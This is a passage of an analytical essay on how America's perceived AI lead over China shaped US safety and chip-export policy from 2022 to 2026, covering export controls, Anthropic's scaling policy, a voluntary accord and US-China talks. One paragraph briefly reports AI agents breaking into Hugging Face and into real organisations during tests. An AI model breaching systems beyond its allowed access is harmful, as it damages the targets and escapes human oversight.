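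| Sept–Oct 2026 | Ahead and must stay ahead | Dialogue and incident channel | Voluntary accord, Super Intelligence Force |
| Nov 2026 | Ahead "by a lot" | Curbs on chips in other countries, pledge on military decisions | Talk of "reasonable" rules |

### 2022 to 2024: chip controls and a safety order

In September 2022 Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, changed the official aim of American export policy. The policy had worked on a sliding scale, under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For technologies such as advanced chips, he said, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Under the new aim, the government could no longer treat a comfortable lead as a reason to stop adding restrictions.

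On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed the H800, a slower chip for China that stayed just inside the limits. On 17 October 2023 the department extended the restrictions to cover it. Thirteen days later President Biden signed an order requiring developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests. The government pressed its advantage and took a step towards restraint in the same month, with the same view of its lead. That December Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that America was a couple of years ahead and would not let China catch up.

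Critics of regulation had warned that rules would end the American lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May 2023 that one danger of regulation was slowing American companies so much that China moved faster. The following month, in the Foreign Affairs article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Chinese language models trailed American ones and depended on foreign research and hardware, and that Chinese developers also had to satisfy the state's censors. They concluded that the United States could regulate its own companies without being overtaken.

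Their reasoning is close to that of the 2013 race model, in which a longer known lead allows more safety. But it depended on how far China lagged in mid-2023, and that could change while a law was still in force. Biden's order didn't really test the argument, because it didn't require any laboratory to delay a model. Washington therefore gave up almost none of its lead, which may have been two years.

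In 2024 the Biden administration again combined talks with export controls. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May, and in November Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need.

### 2025: DeepSeek and the plan to win

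On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a free-to-download model that reasons through a problem before it answers. It roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment.

The comparison with Sputnik is loose, because in 1957 the Soviet Union did something the United States had not yet done, whereas DeepSeek showed that it was close behind the United States. DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, which led some people to conclude that export controls had failed and others, including Amodei, to conclude that tighter controls had become more important.

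Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and before markets had noticed it. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, so DeepSeek can't explain that month's biggest change in safety policy. R1 did give Trump's officials a good argument for a policy they had already chosen. Three weeks later in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance told other governments that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

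The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan's first sentence puts the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance". Most of the plan concerns removing regulations, building data centres faster and selling American AI to allies. It also calls for research into how models work and for government tests of dangerous capabilities, but it does not propose giving up any of the lead to improve safety.

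By then officials thought the lead was much smaller. In June 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, estimated that China was perhaps three to six months behind. The administration went on to loosen the chip controls, whereas a government that wanted the widest possible lead would probably have tightened them. In April it had required licences for the H20, another weakened Nvidia chip, but it let sales resume in July. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government.

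Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, had defended the H20 sales by arguing that weaker American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. On that view, selling chips is also a way to press the advantage. In practice, the sales brought back the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. Trump still favored that approach in November 2026, when he suggested on Fox News that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

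The lock-in has not gone well. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind.

### 2026: pausing only from in front

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants in place as its models grow more capable. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

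The new policy openly makes restraint depend on the company's lead rather than the country's. Even if the company were far ahead of every Chinese laboratory, the policy would not make it pause while OpenAI was close behind. The company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. Intelligence on China would matter to that judgement only if a Chinese laboratory were its closest competitor.

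Amodei applied similar reasoning to the whole country in September, when he proposed pacing AI through outside evaluators working in companies, coordination among companies in democracies and, eventually, global coordination. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he does not want to halt training. He also accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down alone. If they went beyond that limit, Chinese projects could move ahead, which he considers a serious danger to national security.

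If America were six months ahead and China kept its full pace, American laboratories could run at half speed for a year before China caught up. They would lose half a month of lead every month. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last two years. If Washington insisted on keeping a three-month lead, both periods would halve.

Amodei would lengthen those periods by slowing China down. He wants to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protect laboratories against theft. He thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. In the example, if they cut China's pace to 80 percent of normal, American laboratories could run at half speed for twenty months instead of twelve. His plan therefore presses the advantage to make restraint possible and, unlike Clayton's, proposes a use for the extra time.

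This calculation leaves out part of the competition. Kumari, citing Fortune, reports that Chinese models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks that one measurement company tracks, at about a fifth of the cost of American models. Chinese open models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in the previous year. If the United States slowed its frontier development, China could still win customers with cheaper models, even if its best model remained months behind.

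Trump agreed with Amodei that America was ahead but rejected his view that the lead gave laboratories time they could use. Trump said the country had to keep its advantage because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Reuters report that Kumari cites. He thought laboratories would lose the lead by slowing down.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The voluntary accord of 29 September was Washington's first general response to the calls for pacing, and it set no limit on the companies' speed. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. The first purpose he gave for it was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). The force must also protect Americans' interests and report on risks. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumer groups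 and religious organisations as well as AI companies.

Its membership favours security over regulation. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the members include the vice-president, the secretary of war and the treasury secretary. It interprets the choice of Clayton as a move from managing relations with Silicon Valley to guarding a strategic asset. In June Trump had already ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI systems faster.

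The force first met on 15 October. Two days earlier, prosecutors had announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an office where staff discussed product plans and work for the government. Clayton said the case showed why winning the race was a "national security prerogative" (Frudd 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). That doesn't quite follow, because an alleged spy inside a laboratory is a reason for better security, which protects the lead without faster development. Developing faster would leave more to steal if security stayed poor.

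Bessent made the strongest official case against slowing down. "We must stay ahead," he told CNBC on 20 November, arguing that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). If he is right, the lead is itself a safety measure, and giving it up to be more cautious would make the country less safe.

Strong models help defenders, but some of the danger comes from leading American models, and staying ahead of China doesn't remove it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models had also breached real organisations in testing. In September, Anthropic reported that Iran had used the company's models to track American warships.

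### The dialogue with Beijing

The two governments agreed to new AI talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials quoted in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. A safety dialogue can therefore also help the leading country confirm its lead.

The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called it the first dialogue on AI, but it was the first only in the trade channel, since the Geneva meeting came two years earlier. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

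ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the American and Chinese texts are almost identical, but the American text promises the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese text "in" November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing through the trade channel. The exchange had not yet taken place on 24 November, when the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote about the talks in Caixin, a Chinese business publication.

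Bessent, who leads for the American side, expects the dialogue to cover prompt warnings of serious incidents, and methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Abiri also thinks the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gives a fuller agenda. The account, which is linked to China's state broadcaster, wants the two sides to agree on:

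- what counts as a serious risk or a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't;
- how to bring more countries into the discussion.

None of these proposals limits the speed of development. A shared definition and a hotline would make accidents less likely to turn into crises and would barely shrink the leader's advantage. They could matter later, because two governments that cannot agree on what an incident is could not verify a slowdown. Amodei thinks a broad limit on speed would be very hard to negotiate because the incentive to cheat would be enormous. He suggests starting with bans on particular dangerous uses or joint tests for acute risks.

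Trump and Xi agreed on one such ban when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This goes well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. The two governments have not explained which actions count as major or how either would verify the other's compliance. Seven weeks before the meeting, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced a new command to expand the use of AI and drones.

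Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Trump had put off tougher limits, saying nobody would want to insult China just before arriving. On the way home he said America was leading "by a lot" and both countries wanted moderate rules that would not "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

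### How the lead looks from Beijing

When Washington introduced the 2022 chip controls, China's foreign ministry accused it of abusing them to keep its technological hegemony. A year later, in its Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Amodei's first two steps could easily look like such a group to Beijing, because companies in democracies would agree on a pace while their governments cut off China's chips. Even a Chinese official who believed the slowdown was sincere could object that the plan is meant to preserve the lead, and Amodei openly says that it must. The Baruch Plan was open to a similar objection.

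Chinese commentary on the talks is more practical than that suspicion might suggest. Yuyuan Tantian says that people involved on both sides are more optimistic than a few months earlier. It cites a suggestion by Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, that his state could build trust first because Washington may move slowly. But it insists that China must take full part in any discussion of rules. China's government has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

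In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The report also quotes He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who said Washington had introduced negative factors with its new chip rule and needed to take concrete steps to address them. Chinese negotiators therefore have a reason to discuss safety and chips together, while American officials describe them as separate subjects.

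China's conduct gives some evidence of how a laggard responds to being behind. After a Google DeepMind program beat the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. After the chip controls, Chinese companies stockpiled Nvidia chips, and in May 2024 the state set up a 344 billion yuan fund (about $47 billion) for its semiconductor industry. China did not give up, although a laggard that is far enough behind does so in several of the race models.

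China didn't ease off when the gap narrowed. Three months after DeepSeek's success, Xi told the Politburo that China had to recognise the gaps and redouble its efforts. In the same speech he called for AI laws and an early-warning system. Chinese regulators had already required security assessments for many public chatbots in 2023, when Chinese models were further behind. Those rules barely address loss of control, so they don't show that a trailing country will accept slower progress. But they are evidence against the claim that competition prevents a state in second place from regulating AI at all.

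The chip controls probably pushed China to make its own chips sooner, though it had already wanted to for years. Its immediate responses have varied. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers need, then suspended them weeks later under a trade truce. In November 2026 it threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule while receiving Trump with unusual warmth. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thinks Beijing is courting him to stop the controls from escalating. China seems more likely to be trying to gain time while it is behind than preparing to take a big risk.

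### Other explanations

Washington's perceived lead over China explains at most part of its changes in AI safety policy. The table fits the idea that a longer lead brings more restraint, since Washington imposed reporting duties when it thought it was two years ahead, dropped them when the gap looked small, and returned to safety measures when it felt secure again. But Trump's party had promised the repeal before DeepSeek appeared, and Trump claimed a lead both before and after he began to accept oversight.

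Party affiliation explains domestic AI rules better than it explains policy towards China. Biden made safety reports compulsory, while Trump repealed the requirement and has mostly preferred voluntary commitments. Both restricted chip exports to China. Congress does not divide neatly by party either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, which supporters had defended partly as a way to beat China. The parties may now be moving apart. After Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterms, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

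AI companies pressed the administration for different policies. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and the administration let it sell the H20 and then the H200. Anthropic wanted tighter controls and got some of them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had abruptly resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, which may have weakened the case for selling. Trump's concern for "trillions of dollars of value" suggests that he cares about AI companies' worth as well as their position against China, and he would have reason to care about their worth even if China had no AI industry.

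Incidents are the best explanation for the turn towards oversight in the autumn of 2026. The breaches came first, then the calls to slow down, then the accord and the demand that companies report failures. Incidents explain the dialogue less well, because the two presidents agreed to hold it in May, before the July break-in at Hugging Face. They probably influenced its content, since officials would want a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summer of them.

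Trade explains much of the rest. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, run the AI talks alongside negotiations over tariffs and rare earths. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Sky News Arabia reports that Trump and Xi plan to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. A president who wants a deal has reason to soften chip controls before each summit, whatever he thinks of the lead. The administration is also divided. Bessent complained in November about delays at Lutnick's department in restricting certain Nvidia chips, so even the efforts to press the advantage didn't come from the single decision-maker that the race models assume.

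### Whether a confidential report changed a decision

The administration has not publicly cited a laboratory's confidential account of America's lead to justify any of these decisions. Sullivan set his aim in 2022, before developers had to report to the government. Biden's reporting rules lasted about fifteen months and led to no known change in policy. Officials in both administrations defended their policies by citing published models and chip sales and by making general claims of American leadership.

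The closest case is the demand for incident reports in October 2026, which followed Anthropic's disclosure. The disclosure to officials changed policy, but it concerned a failure, not a lead. The arrest at OpenAI also prompted Clayton to speak about winning, and the evidence for that came from a court complaint.

Secret evidence may still have influenced Trump. If the NSA's tests of American models, combined with intelligence on China, persuaded him that he could safely agree to the accord, he would have good reason not to say so, just as Eisenhower could not cite the U-2 photographs. But Trump was repealing safety rules and promising to win before those tests began, and he still says that America must stay ahead. A secret report could have made him more confident of his policy without changing it. To show that such reports changed his policy, historians would need records of when he received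 them and what he had planned to do before reading them.
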